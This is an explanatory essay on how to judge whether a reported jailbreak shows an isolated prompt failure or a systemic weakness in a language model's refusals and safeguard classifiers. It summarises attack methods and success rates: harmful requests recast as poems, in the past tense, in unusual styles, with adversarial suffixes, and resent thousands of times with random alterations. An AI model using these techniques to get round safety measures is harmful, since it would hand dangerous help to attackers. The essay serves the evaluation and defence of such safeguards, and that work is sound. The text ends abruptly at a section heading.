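# Telling systemic model weaknesses apart from isolated prompt failures

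## What one failed prompt shows and what it leaves open

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or malware, and usually add further safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what these protections are meant to prevent. Reports of jailbreaks tend to describe a single prompt and the model's response. Some failures are specific to the exact input and disappear when the wording changes slightly, while others come from a weakness that thousands of other inputs would also expose, and one such report isn't enough to tell which kind it describes.

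Here, "request" means what the user wants from the model, regardless of phrasing, and "prompt" means the full text the model receives, including the request and anything added to it.

### A poem about passwords

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 harmful requests as short poems and gave each poem once to each of 25 models. They withheld the real poems and published a harmless stand-in about a baker and a secret oven, whose closing lines ask for the method of making a layered cake. The real poems also begin with a little imagery and then give an instruction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe response to one that asks for help cracking passwords. The same model gave unsafe responses to only about 10% of 1,200 harmful requests in plain prose, so it normally refuses such requests.

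Suppose that this one poem and this one response are all that anybody has. What could lie behind them?

A single failure may be just chance. A language model maps a prompt to a probability distribution over responses, and the software that runs the model draws one response from it, a word or part of a word at a time. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most likely continuation, and at higher values it sometimes picks less likely ones. So under given settings, each prompt *p* has some probability θ(*p*) of producing a failure, and a single failed run shows only that θ(*p*) is above zero.

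In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 plainly worded harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open models. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different verdicts across runs, counting a move from refusal to partial help as a difference. Most of the instability was in requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable what a model ought to do, while requests about self-harm were almost perfectly stable. A single reported failure could therefore be a random lapse, though that explanation is less plausible when the request is flagrant. Larger models may behave differently.

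Another possibility is that something about this particular poem defeats the model and that verse in general does not. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, failed on 2 of the 20 poems. But when Bisconti and colleagues had another model turn the 1,200 prose requests into verse, Haiku gave unsafe responses to 0.6% of the verses, against 2.3% of the prose originals. Verse as such was no help against it. DeepSeek's chat model V3.1 failed on 19 of the 20 poems, and its unsafe responses went from 9% in prose to 77% in verse. Somebody who reported one successful poem against Haiku and somebody who reported one against DeepSeek would be handing over the same kind of evidence about very different situations. (The comparison is a bit rough. The machine-made verses cover other subjects and may be weaker poems, so Haiku could still have trouble with good ones.)

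Or the weakness may extend beyond verse. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) rewrote harmful requests in five other styles, including scholastic theology, bureaucratic language and stream of consciousness, and tested 7,047 prompts on 31 models. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, and the restyled versions 36.8% to 64.7%, depending on the style. Each restyled prompt also set the model an analytical task, such as settling a theological debate, so wording alone does not explain the gap. Still, the password poem could easily be one example of this broader weakness.

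A single report does little to distinguish among these explanations. Suppose the poem fails 5% of the time if the cause is a lapse, and 90% of the time if the cause is either a quirk of the poem or a broad weakness, which differ in whether similar prompts fail too. One observed failure then favours each of the other two explanations over a lapse by 18 to 1, but it doesn't help decide between them because both make the failure equally likely. The 18 to 1 ratio also depends on how many times the reporter tried the prompt. If they tried it 20 times and reported only a failure, a prompt with a 5% failure rate would have produced such a report 64% of the time.

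### Where refusals come from

The way models learn to refuse gives a general reason to take the broad explanation seriously. In safety training, developers train a model on examples of prompts and responses, with some signal of which responses they prefer, but they can't include every wording of every harmful request. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) points out that the method therefore depends on models generalising from a few examples of each harmful behaviour. Models often do, and refusals learned in one language tend to carry over to others. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion put harmful requests into the past tense, asking how people used to do something, the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 1% to 57% on a single attempt. The model could still follow the reworded requests, but its refusals often did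 not carry over to them.

Besides training their models, developers run safeguard classifiers, separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic describes its own as smaller, automated AI systems, and OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and detection after the fact. A harmful response that reaches a user has got past every blocking layer that was switched on, and the report may not show which one should have caught it. In the past-tense experiments, the change of tense weakened both the trained refusals and the input filters on OpenAI's o1 models, which blocked 78% of the direct requests and 27% of the past-tense ones.

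Most reports of model failures come from people who were looking for them. Red teaming is the deliberate search for failures in a system, usually by people acting as adversaries. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The paper also criticizes AI red teaming for narrowing into a hunt for flaws in individual models, when the original purpose was to question the assumptions behind a whole plan. Red teamers discard the prompts that the model refused and keep the one that worked, and this selection can make an isolated lapse look like a systemic weakness.

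### Deciding that a failure happened

A test also needs a judge to decide whether the response was a failure. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for refusal phrases, or, most often now, another language model with written instructions. Bisconti and colleagues used three language models and counted a response as unsafe when at least two of them classified it that way. People checked a sample and settled the doubtful cases. The instructions defined unsafe responses to include step-by-step guidance and any "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request, so a response could count as unsafe without giving working instructions for cracking a password.

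A recorded failure may be the judge's error, because judges differ from one another and a single judge can be inconsistent. When Larsen switched judges on the same responses from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with inconsistent verdicts fell from 32% to 27%. Some of the apparent instability in another model came from the judge giving different labels at different times.

With a judge in place it becomes possible to count. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, under a stated set of requests and a stated judge, that succeed:

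attack success rate = (attempts judged successful) / (all attempts)

The success rate depends on how it is measured. The 57% for GPT-4o came from one attempt per request. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed 20 attempts and counted a request as broken if any of them worked, the rate rose to 88%. With a different language model as judge, the 20-attempt rate was 65%. All three figures are for GPT-4o on the same 100 requests.

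The rate is also an average, so it can hide differences between prompts. A rate of 10% could mean that every prompt fails one time in ten, which looks like lapses, or that a tenth of the prompts fail every time and the rest never do, which looks like something specific about the prompts that fail. For example, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that over most of the temperature range, raising the temperature hardly changed the average success rate on a set of 100 harmful prompts, but the failure probabilities of the individual prompts spread out considerably.

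### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had a vocabulary for this sort of problem well before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which people conflate in ordinary speech. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and it can lie dormant until a suitable input activates it.

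Suppose a program copies a user's name into a fixed amount of memory without checking the name's length. The missing check is the fault. A very long name activates it, the copy overwrites neighbouring memory (the error), and the program crashes (the failure). An engineer can trace the crash to the line that does the copying, add the check, run the long name again, and rerun the older tests to make sure the repair broke nothing. The engineer can also confirm, by reading the new line, that it handles every long name, including those nobody has tried. Avižienis and colleagues observed that most development faults left in large software are elusive, with activation conditions so intricate that engineers struggle to reproduce them. These faults are harder to trace, but they are still in particular lines of code that an engineer can find.

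A trained model has no such line. The harmful response is the failure, and the error is whatever in the model's internal activity was leading towards it. The fault is somewhere in the model's billions of numerical weights, in a classifier's weights, or in both. The same weights produce the refusal of the prose version and the answer to the poem. In the 2004 vocabulary, the poem is an attack, an external fault that can do harm only where the system already contains an internal fault, called a vulnerability. The vulnerability is the fault that needs repair, because it would remain even if the poem did not exist.

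Investigators have to infer the fault from a pattern of failures, and the inference can be wrong. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which features of poems lead a model to give unsafe answers, using one open model, Qwen3-14B, and 30 matched pairs of prose and verse. They removed poetic devices from the poems one at a time and added them to the prose. Adding rhyme turned 7 of the 30 prose refusals into unsafe answers, but the cause was a change in vocabulary, because the researchers had replaced blatantly harmful words to make the lines rhyme. When they put the harmful words back into the poems and took them out of the prose, verdicts changed again, whereas substituting fairly neutral words had no consistent effect. They concluded that no single device is responsible and that the failures come from an accumulation of stylistic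 oddities without the words the model learned to refuse.

The researchers also looked inside the model, using a larger set of about 2,400 prompts, half prose and half verse. A simple classifier could tell poems from prose almost perfectly using the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each new word draws on earlier ones. It was much worse at telling which prompts would succeed within either form. This is suggestive at most, since it covers only one mid-sized model, but it shows how hard it is to locate a failure. Even with full access to the weights, the researchers could see that the model processed verse differently but could not identify what had failed.

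### Who needs to know

An engineer needs to know which kind of failure the password poem was before choosing a fix. If it was a lapse, a lower temperature or a second check on outputs may be enough. If only this poem and its close variants get through, blocking them will do. If refusals generally fail to carry over to unfamiliar styles, the engineer has to change the training or the classifiers, and the system will then refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of harmful requests. When such refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, while refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. Anthropic acknowledges the same trade-off for classifiers, where a wider safety margin blocks more harmless prompts. These side effects are hard to justify if the failure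 was only a lapse. The engineer also can't choose the right fix from a success rate alone. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different vulnerabilities and need different defences.

It is hard for the evaluator to decide what population the failure belongs to. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate, much like a survival rate in a medical trial. To define what it estimates, they require a stated threat model, which fixes what counts as success, which harmful requests are in scope and what the attacker may do. Without one, 3.84% and 64.7% are both defensible summaries of the models that Galisai and colleagues tested. Better results also need this context. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for GPT-5.6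 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the refusal rate doesn't show whether the remaining 8.5% are scattered lapses or one style of prompt that works nearly every time, a difference that would matter a great deal to an attacker.

Officials are usually the last to see a report of a failed prompt and know the least about how it came about. They may also find that the parties disagree about whether anything failed, as when a hacker published what they described as a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it was not one. Galisai and colleagues argue that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers should be able to demonstrate control when an adversary varies the prompt, not only when the harmful prompt is familiar. A single screenshot cannot show whether a provider has that control. Officials who treat every screenshot as proof of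 a broken system will spend a lot of time on isolated lapses. If they accept "we have blocked that prompt" as an answer, they still won't know whether other wordings get through.

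## Isolated failure and systemic weakness defined

Whether other wordings get through is partly a matter of counting. The failure probability θ(*p*) describes only one prompt. To say anything about others, an evaluator has to name a set of variations *V* and give each variation *v* a weight *w*(*v*), with the weights adding up to one. The average failure rate over that set is

F(*V*) = Σ *w*(*v*) θ(*v*), summed over every *v* in *V*.

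The weights represent how often each variation occurs. Software testers call weights that match real use an operational profile. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, contrast this profile with the choices of a tester who deliberately looks for failures. The same program can have a low failure rate under one and a high rate under the other. For example, ordinary users rarely make requests in verse, but someone who has read about the password poem might make every request that way.

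The choice of *V* matters at least as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the password poem and ten lightly edited copies of it each fail 90% of the time, and that 200 other poems making the same request each fail 1% of the time. With equal weights, the average failure rate is 90% over the eleven near-copies and about 6% over all 211 poems. The model is the same in both calculations, so any claim that the failure is systemic must specify the set of prompts it covers.

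Whether a weakness is systemic is also a matter of degree. Bisconti and colleagues' machine-generated verse prompts hardly ever worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 and usually worked on DeepSeek's V3.1. Few people would struggle to classify either result, but there is no natural cutoff between them. It helps to compare the failure rate on verse with the rate on the prose originals. DeepSeek failed far less often on the prose, so verse made a large difference. If it had failed just as often on the prose, the weakness would be real but unrelated to verse.

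Anybody can reach a rate of 100% by putting only the prompts that failed into *V*. *V* therefore needs a description that somebody could write down before seeing the results, such as "poems that request help with cybercrime".

### Failure regions

Software testers use the term "failure region" for the set of inputs on which the same weakness produces failures. In *Data diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1988) examined such regions in several experimental programs, with the aim of helping critical software, such as avionics, survive undiscovered faults. Their 1986 report of the same title had observed that faults often cause failures only in special cases, and that for some programs, the same input can be expressed in many logically equivalent ways. A system could therefore run one program on several versions of an input and choose the output by vote. This works when the failure region is small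 enough for some of the versions to fall outside it. Rewording a prompt relies on the same idea, and if most rewordings avoid the failure, the region is probably narrow.

Later writers defined the region in two different ways. *Analytical Derivation of Software Failure Regions* (Shimeall, Bolchoz and Griffin, 1991) defines it by its fault, as the set of all inputs that one fault turns into failures. This set may consist of several separate pieces. An input belongs to it if the program reaches the faulty code, the faulty code produces a wrong internal state, and the wrong state carries through to the output. The paper's method derives the region from a known fault, whereas someone with a failed prompt has to work back from the failure.

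Frankl and colleagues define a failure region as a collection of failing inputs that some change to the program fixes exactly, without adding new failures. They distrust the word "fault" because, in their view, faults "have no unique characterization". Programmers infer the fault from the change that made the failure go away, and infinitely many other changes would have done the same. If one change repairs one group of failures and another repairs a second group, a clever programmer can always write a third that repairs both, so there is no point in arguing about how many bugs there "really" were.

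### Three accounts

These two definitions, together with the average failure rate, give three accounts of what makes a failure a property of the model.

On the breadth account, a failure is systemic relative to *V* when F(*V*) is well above the failure rate on a comparison set that lacks the feature in question. For requests written in verse, the comparison set would be the same requests in prose. An evaluator can refute a claim of breadth by drawing a fair sample from *V* and finding that the model fails no more often on it than on the comparison set.

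On the common-cause account, a single internal mechanism produces all the failures in a group. Blocking only that mechanism should make all of them disappear. The account is false if some failures survive, or if different failures respond only to different interventions. Testing it requires access to the model's internals and a candidate mechanism. Sorokoletova and colleagues had full access to a model but could not identify a candidate mechanism for verse.

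A common repair must be a single change to the system that removes all the failures and causes no new ones. Frankl and colleagues' rule against new failures excludes switching the system off, but it still allows a list of blocked prompts, which would make the definition trivial. For a language model, the definition therefore also requires that a change devised from some of the failures remove others that played no part in devising it. If those others survive, or if the change breaks prompts that used to work, that change is not a common repair. Some other change might be, so a single failed repair can't refute the claim that a common repair exists.

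The accounts often agree. They are easier to tell apart on cases where they don't.

### Glitch tokens

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letter by letter. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A glitch token is one that makes the model behave strangely. The best-known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which some older models could not repeat when asked.

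Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced such tokens to a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text, so some of its entries appear rarely or never in the model's training text, and the model learns almost nothing about them. Land and Bartolo picked out suspicious tokens from the model's weights and then checked whether the model could repeat them. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model shared a dataset, failed to repeat 10 of 993 suspects. OLMo, which used the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but trained on different text, failed on about 175 of 993. The models differ in other ways too, but Land and Bartolo also found good evidence for this cause within OLMo, where a token's frequency in the training text closely matched the signs in the weights used to pick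 suspects.

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed that 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was affected. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to ten models, counting a token as a glitch if the model could not repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Between 11.86% and 19.50% of the vocabulary failed. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 53 tokens in one version of Mistral 7B, while *GlitchPatch* counted 6,240 in another version with the same size of vocabulary. Most of that gap must come from the definition of failure. Many of the extra tokens may have little to do with missing training data, since models often miscount the letters in ordinary words too.

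Even under the narrow definition, the breadth account's answer depends on which prompts are counted. Glitch tokens hardly matter across everyday prompts, but the model may fail nearly every time on prompts that contain one particular glitch token.

The evidence on common repair is also mixed, and whether one exists depends on which changes are allowed. Tang and colleagues first tried a uniform change, deleting the rules by which the tokenizer assembles glitch tokens, so that the model would receive smaller and more familiar pieces. In Llama 3.1 8B this repaired 37% of the glitch tokens but broke about 10% of the normal ones, and the total number of failures rose. The tokenizer builds some normal words from glitch tokens. Without "rastructure", for example, it could no longer build "Infrastructure" as one piece. Rules that split only the glitch tokens, all in the same way, repaired at most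 54%. Searching for the best split for each token separately repaired 85% on average and left the normal tokens alone, but this amounts to thousands of individual repairs. An earlier method that trains a single add-on module inside the model repaired 71%, and many of the failures might never have arisen if developers had trained the tokenizer and model on the same text.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported a very broad failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented facts about fictitious people, such as who composed a piece called *Abyssal Melodies*, and trained GPT-3 on them with either the name or the description first. Given a description, the model could name the person 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but almost never if the name had. In the name-first case, the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

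Their results on real people are more tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son. Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure region covers only facts learned in training in one order and then requested in the other.

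*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, "every poodle is a dog" does not imply "every dog is a poodle", so a model that does not reverse the first statement has not failed. Including such pairs in the set *V* would overstate the weakness.

The curse persisted in 2026 under ordinary training to predict the next word. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found accuracy near zero on four sets of reversed facts, even though training had included many other facts in both orders. The cause seems to be word order rather than a poor grasp of inverse relations. In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

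Some partial repairs do not require writing out the reversed facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added training sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no new information. This raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. They also proved why this could help, using a one-layer network in which the "wife" relation is the exact negative of the "husband" relation. That network gives the right name the same score as every other candidate when trained on forward facts alone, but a strictly higher score when the added sentences are included.

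Coda-Forno and colleagues changed the training task instead, hiding parts of each sentence and having the model fill them in. Accuracy on reversed celebrity facts rose to 45% in a model with 4 billion parameters and to 86% in a smaller model of a different design. Accuracy fell back to zero when training never required the model to recover the first-named entity. So a single change repaired many failures, as the common-repair account requires.

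However, the repaired models do not seem to have learned that the two sentences state the same fact. When Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal activity for a fact and for its reverse, the two were far apart, and a simple classifier often couldn't distinguish such a pair from two facts without that link. The model appears to store the reverse as an extra entry. The measurement covers only a few facts in small models, and it would miss a more complicated link. If it is right, the common cause lies in the training procedure. Each reverse fact is missing separately, so the finished model has no single broken part that an engineer could fix.

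### A suffix for one request, and a failure in a million

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually found by automated search, that an attacker adds to a request. If a suffix gets a model to answer one request but has no effect on any other, the failure is as isolated as possible when the request varies and the suffix stays fixed.

But an attacker can change the string. Let *V* instead contain many requests, each paired with whatever suffix the same search finds for it. If the search nearly always succeeds, every suffix is an isolated failure, but the model's weakness to the search is very broad. Under the common-cause account, we can't classify these failures until somebody examines the model's internals, since the strings may all disturb the same mechanism or may each exploit a separate accident. As for repair, blocking one string is easy but provides no information about the others.

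Suppose a tester runs one prompt a million times and sees one failure. The true failure rate is probably between 0.03 and 5.6 per million, at 95% confidence. By the breadth account this is negligible, although a service that handled a billion similar prompts a day would have between 25 and 5,600 such failures daily. If the tester had instead run a million different prompts once each, the one that failed might fail every time, and rerunning it would soon show whether it does.

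Even a failure this rare could have a cause common to all prompts. When the temperature is above zero, the software occasionally draws a very unlikely word, and the model continues from it. If that caused the failure, the same thing could happen on any prompt, and changing the software so that it never draws the least likely words would prevent all such failures.

Testing can do little to confirm this. Frankl and colleagues conclude that when a program's failures are extremely rare in use, ordinary sampling has almost no chance of finding them. A deliberate search might find them, but even if it led to a nearly perfect program, showing that the program was nearly perfect would take an infeasible amount of ordinary testing.

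### What the accounts are good for

Breadth, a shared cause and a common repair are separate criteria for a systemic weakness, and none implies another. A broad pattern of failures can have several causes, each responsible for part of it. A shared cause can affect too few inputs to show up in any survey, as with glitch tokens. A single repair can fix every failure without correcting anything they had in common.

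Behaviour alone can't establish mechanism either. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that give the same output for every input but represent those inputs differently internally. Both fail on exactly the same inputs, so testing how broadly they fail can't distinguish them, yet an intervention designed for the internals of one will generally not have the same effect in the other.

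Here, a systemic weakness is a feature of a model or its safeguards that causes failures across a describable set of inputs. This definition takes breadth from the first account and a cause from the second. An isolated failure largely disappears under changes to the prompt that should not matter. The evidence nearly always concerns breadth, because anyone with access to the model can collect it and anyone else can check it. A high F(*V*) makes a systemic weakness likely but does not identify it. Common repair works better as a test of a proposed explanation than as a definition, because whether failures share a repair depends heavily on what the engineer is free to change.

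A sceptic may find all this unnecessary. The model produced the failure, so surely the failure is a property of the model?

In that sense a failure is systemic, and so is every correct answer. Software that samples at a temperature above zero, with no cutoff for unlikely words, gives every possible text some probability, so every model "can" produce every harmful response. That fact doesn't help anyone choose a fix or compare two systems. A claim that a weakness is systemic is a prediction about untried inputs, and it can turn out to be false. Shimeall and colleagues' three conditions also help here. Every failure needs both a fault and an input that activates it, but failures differ in how special that input has to be.

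Some failures don't come from the model alone. Tang and colleagues repaired most glitch tokens by changing how the text was split before it reached the model, without changing the model's weights. Those failures came from the combination of tokenizer and model. Others may come from a safeguard classifier that let something through.

### Odd inputs and learned features

A failure can be systemic even when the input looks like nonsense. The strongest evidence for this comes from image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. In this field, an adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier give a wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these examples, which many researchers had seen as aberrations, come from patterns in the data that help to predict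 the label.

Their definitions use two labels, *y* = +1 or −1. A feature *f* is a function that turns a picture *x* into a number, with an average of zero across the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning the expected value of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if that expected value stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to each picture. A useful, non-robust feature helps the classifier label ordinary pictures, but an adversary can use it to make the classifier fail.

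The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and pick another class, say cat.
2. Change the picture very slightly, until an ordinary classifier labels it a cat. To a person it is still plainly a dog.
3. File it under "cat", and do the same for the whole training set, so that every picture seems to have the wrong label.
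4. Train a new classifier on this set, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The new classifier must have learned useful information from the small changes that people can't see. When Ilyas and colleagues had picked the wrong classes at random, it labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. In a harsher version, they gave all the pictures of one class the same wrong label. A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero, but this one scored 43.7%.

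Two published replies narrow the claim. Gabriel Goh found that in the random version a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that had leaked into the new labels. This objection applies much less to the harsher version, where the visible features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not use these learned features. They fail to carry over to other models, and a classifier trained on them does not learn to recognise ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and hold that learned features are enough for the problem to persist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set of weights.

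There is some doubt about how odd the learned kind looks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of them.

So both kinds exist, and a person cannot tell them apart by looking. The experiment used pictures, though, and a string of gibberish that defeats a language model's refusals may work differently. The string could exploit something the model learned from large amounts of text, in which case other strings would exploit the same weakness and other models might share it, or it could exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. The fact that the string looks strange is not evidence for either explanation.

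### Three meanings of "universal"

Jailbreak reports often describe an attack as universal. The word has at least three meanings, which differ in the set of things the attack is supposed to work across.

Here, "universal attack" means one attack that works on many different requests to the same system, as it usually does in research on suffixes. Gupta and colleagues, for example, developed single suffixes on 25 harmful requests and then tested them on others.

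Xander Davies, whose team at Britain's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading models, uses "universal" in a more demanding sense. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a recorded talk, he means an attack that enables a user to carry out a whole harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. Success on single requests can be a poor guide to this. If an attack works 90% of the time on each of ten necessary steps, and the steps are independent, it succeeds on all ten only 35% of the time. If the attacker can try each step three times and recognise a good answer, the figure is 99%. An attack could also be universal in this sense for one kind of task and useless for another. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

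"Universal" can also mean that an attack works across models, but "transferable" is the clearer word for an attack developed on one model that works on another. Gupta and colleagues developed suffixes on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others, where the success rate of a single attack ranged from 0 to 100%. Bisconti and colleagues use "universal" in the title of their paper on poems to describe a style of writing, rather than a fixed string, that got past many models, some far more often than others.

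## Does the failure recur when the prompt is repeated or reworded?

The easiest way to test a failed prompt is to run it again unchanged. Each run draws a new response from the model's distribution, so repeated runs can be used to estimate θ(*p*), the failure probability of that one prompt. The estimate should exclude the run that led to the report, because that run was reported for failing and counting it would bias the rate upwards.

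If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − θ(*p*))^*n*.

A prompt that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tries. The other 37% of the time, a tester would see no failures and might well close the report.

Runs without a failure set only an upper limit on the failure rate. If a tester sees no failures in 300 runs, the true rate is probably below about 1%, at 95% confidence, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without a failure only 5% of the time. A rate of one in 1,000 is still possible. For a large number of runs, *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. Three runs without a failure rule out very little, since the exact limit is then 63%.

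Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt in safety evaluations. In that study, a single run agreed with the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time, ranging from 98.7% at temperature zero to 90.3% at temperature one. Three runs may be enough for a benchmark, where errors on individual prompts partly cancel out, but they are too few for one reported prompt. Most of Larsen's prompts were stable, and a prompt that somebody has already seen fail is much more likely to be unstable.

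Repeating a prompt is also informative only if the results can vary. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), that variation can come only from randomness in how the attacker encodes the request, in the target, or in the target's defences. If a tester sends a fixed prompt to a perfectly deterministic model, a hundred runs give no more information than one. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee determinism, though. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) notes that two versions of GPT-4 gave varying responses at that setting. It is best to test with the settings that real users get.

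### The average response and the worst one

Some judges give each response a score between 0 (safe or useless) and 1 (fully harmful and helpful). Angell and colleagues collected ten responses to each of 10,329 adversarial prompts from 20 open models, and summarised the ten scores in two ways. With *m* responses and scores *s*₁ to *s*ₘ,

strength = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₘ) / *m*

success = the largest of *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ.

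Suppose one prompt scores 1 once and 0 nine times, so its strength is 0.1 and its success is 1. Another scores 0.5 every time, so its strength and success are both 0.5. The first prompt nearly always fails to get past the safeguards, but an attacker who keeps repeating it eventually gets a fully useful answer, while the second reliably produces a half-useful one.

The mean estimates the usual result of one try and how far the prompt disables the safeguards. The maximum is the worst response sampled, which is what matters to an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a good answer. More runs make the mean more precise without systematically raising or lowering it, but the maximum can only rise, so it means little unless the tester also reports the number of runs. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published conclusions rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons" of success rates,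 and comparing a one-try rate with a best-of-many rate would be a clear example.

### Best-of-N

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that repeats a request to get a model's worst response. Their program sent each request repeatedly with small random changes to the text, such as odd capital letters, that kept it readable. It stopped when a response counted as harmful or the attempts ran out. They used 159 harmful requests and read every flagged response themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful responses to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording, 41% within 100 altered attempts, and 78% within 10,000. Newer models may do much better or worse than these 2024 models.

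Best-of-N combines repetition with very shallow rewording, and repetition explains only part of its success. With 500 attempts per request, altered prompts succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered repeats, depending on the model.

The success rate also rose in a fairly regular way. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

−log(attack success rate) = *a* · *N*^(−*b*),

where *N* is the number of attempts per request, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. When they fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts, it predicted the success rates for text at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the rate follows a clean power law.

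Differences in difficulty between requests can explain the slow climb. If request *i* succeeds with probability *q*ᵢ on each attempt, the success rate after *N* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *q*ᵢ)^*N* over all the requests. Suppose half the requests have a 1% chance per attempt and the other half 0.01%. The average is then 32% after 100 attempts and 82% after 10,000, not far from the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The curve keeps rising long after most of the easier requests have succeeded because the harder ones take many more attempts.

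### Rare failures in heavy use

Developers face the same arithmetic on a larger scale, since users send far more prompts than any test can include. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. They start from the failure probability of each prompt and separate two kinds of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest θ(*p*) among *n* prompts. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the *n* prompts fails when each runs once:

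1 − (1 − θ(*p*₁)) · (1 − θ(*p*₂)) · … · (1 − θ(*p*ₙ)).

If 10,000 prompts each fail once in 10,000 runs, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the aggregate risk is 63%. A developer who examined those prompts one at a time would find nothing worth fixing. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the aggregate risk could be high even though no individual prompt failed often.

To make a forecast, they estimate θ(*p*) for every prompt in the test and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log θ(*p*)). The statistics of extreme values suggest that, at high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to prompts too rare to have appeared in the test.

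Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over all test sizes, the worst-query forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits the whole distribution instead of its tail. The difference matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

A factor of ten is a wide margin. The conditions were also favourable, because the test and deployment prompts came from the same source and the simulated attackers did not adapt to refusals as real ones do. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. Even so, a rough forecast is better than assuming that a model never fails because it didn't fail on 900 prompts.

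### When the judge is wrong

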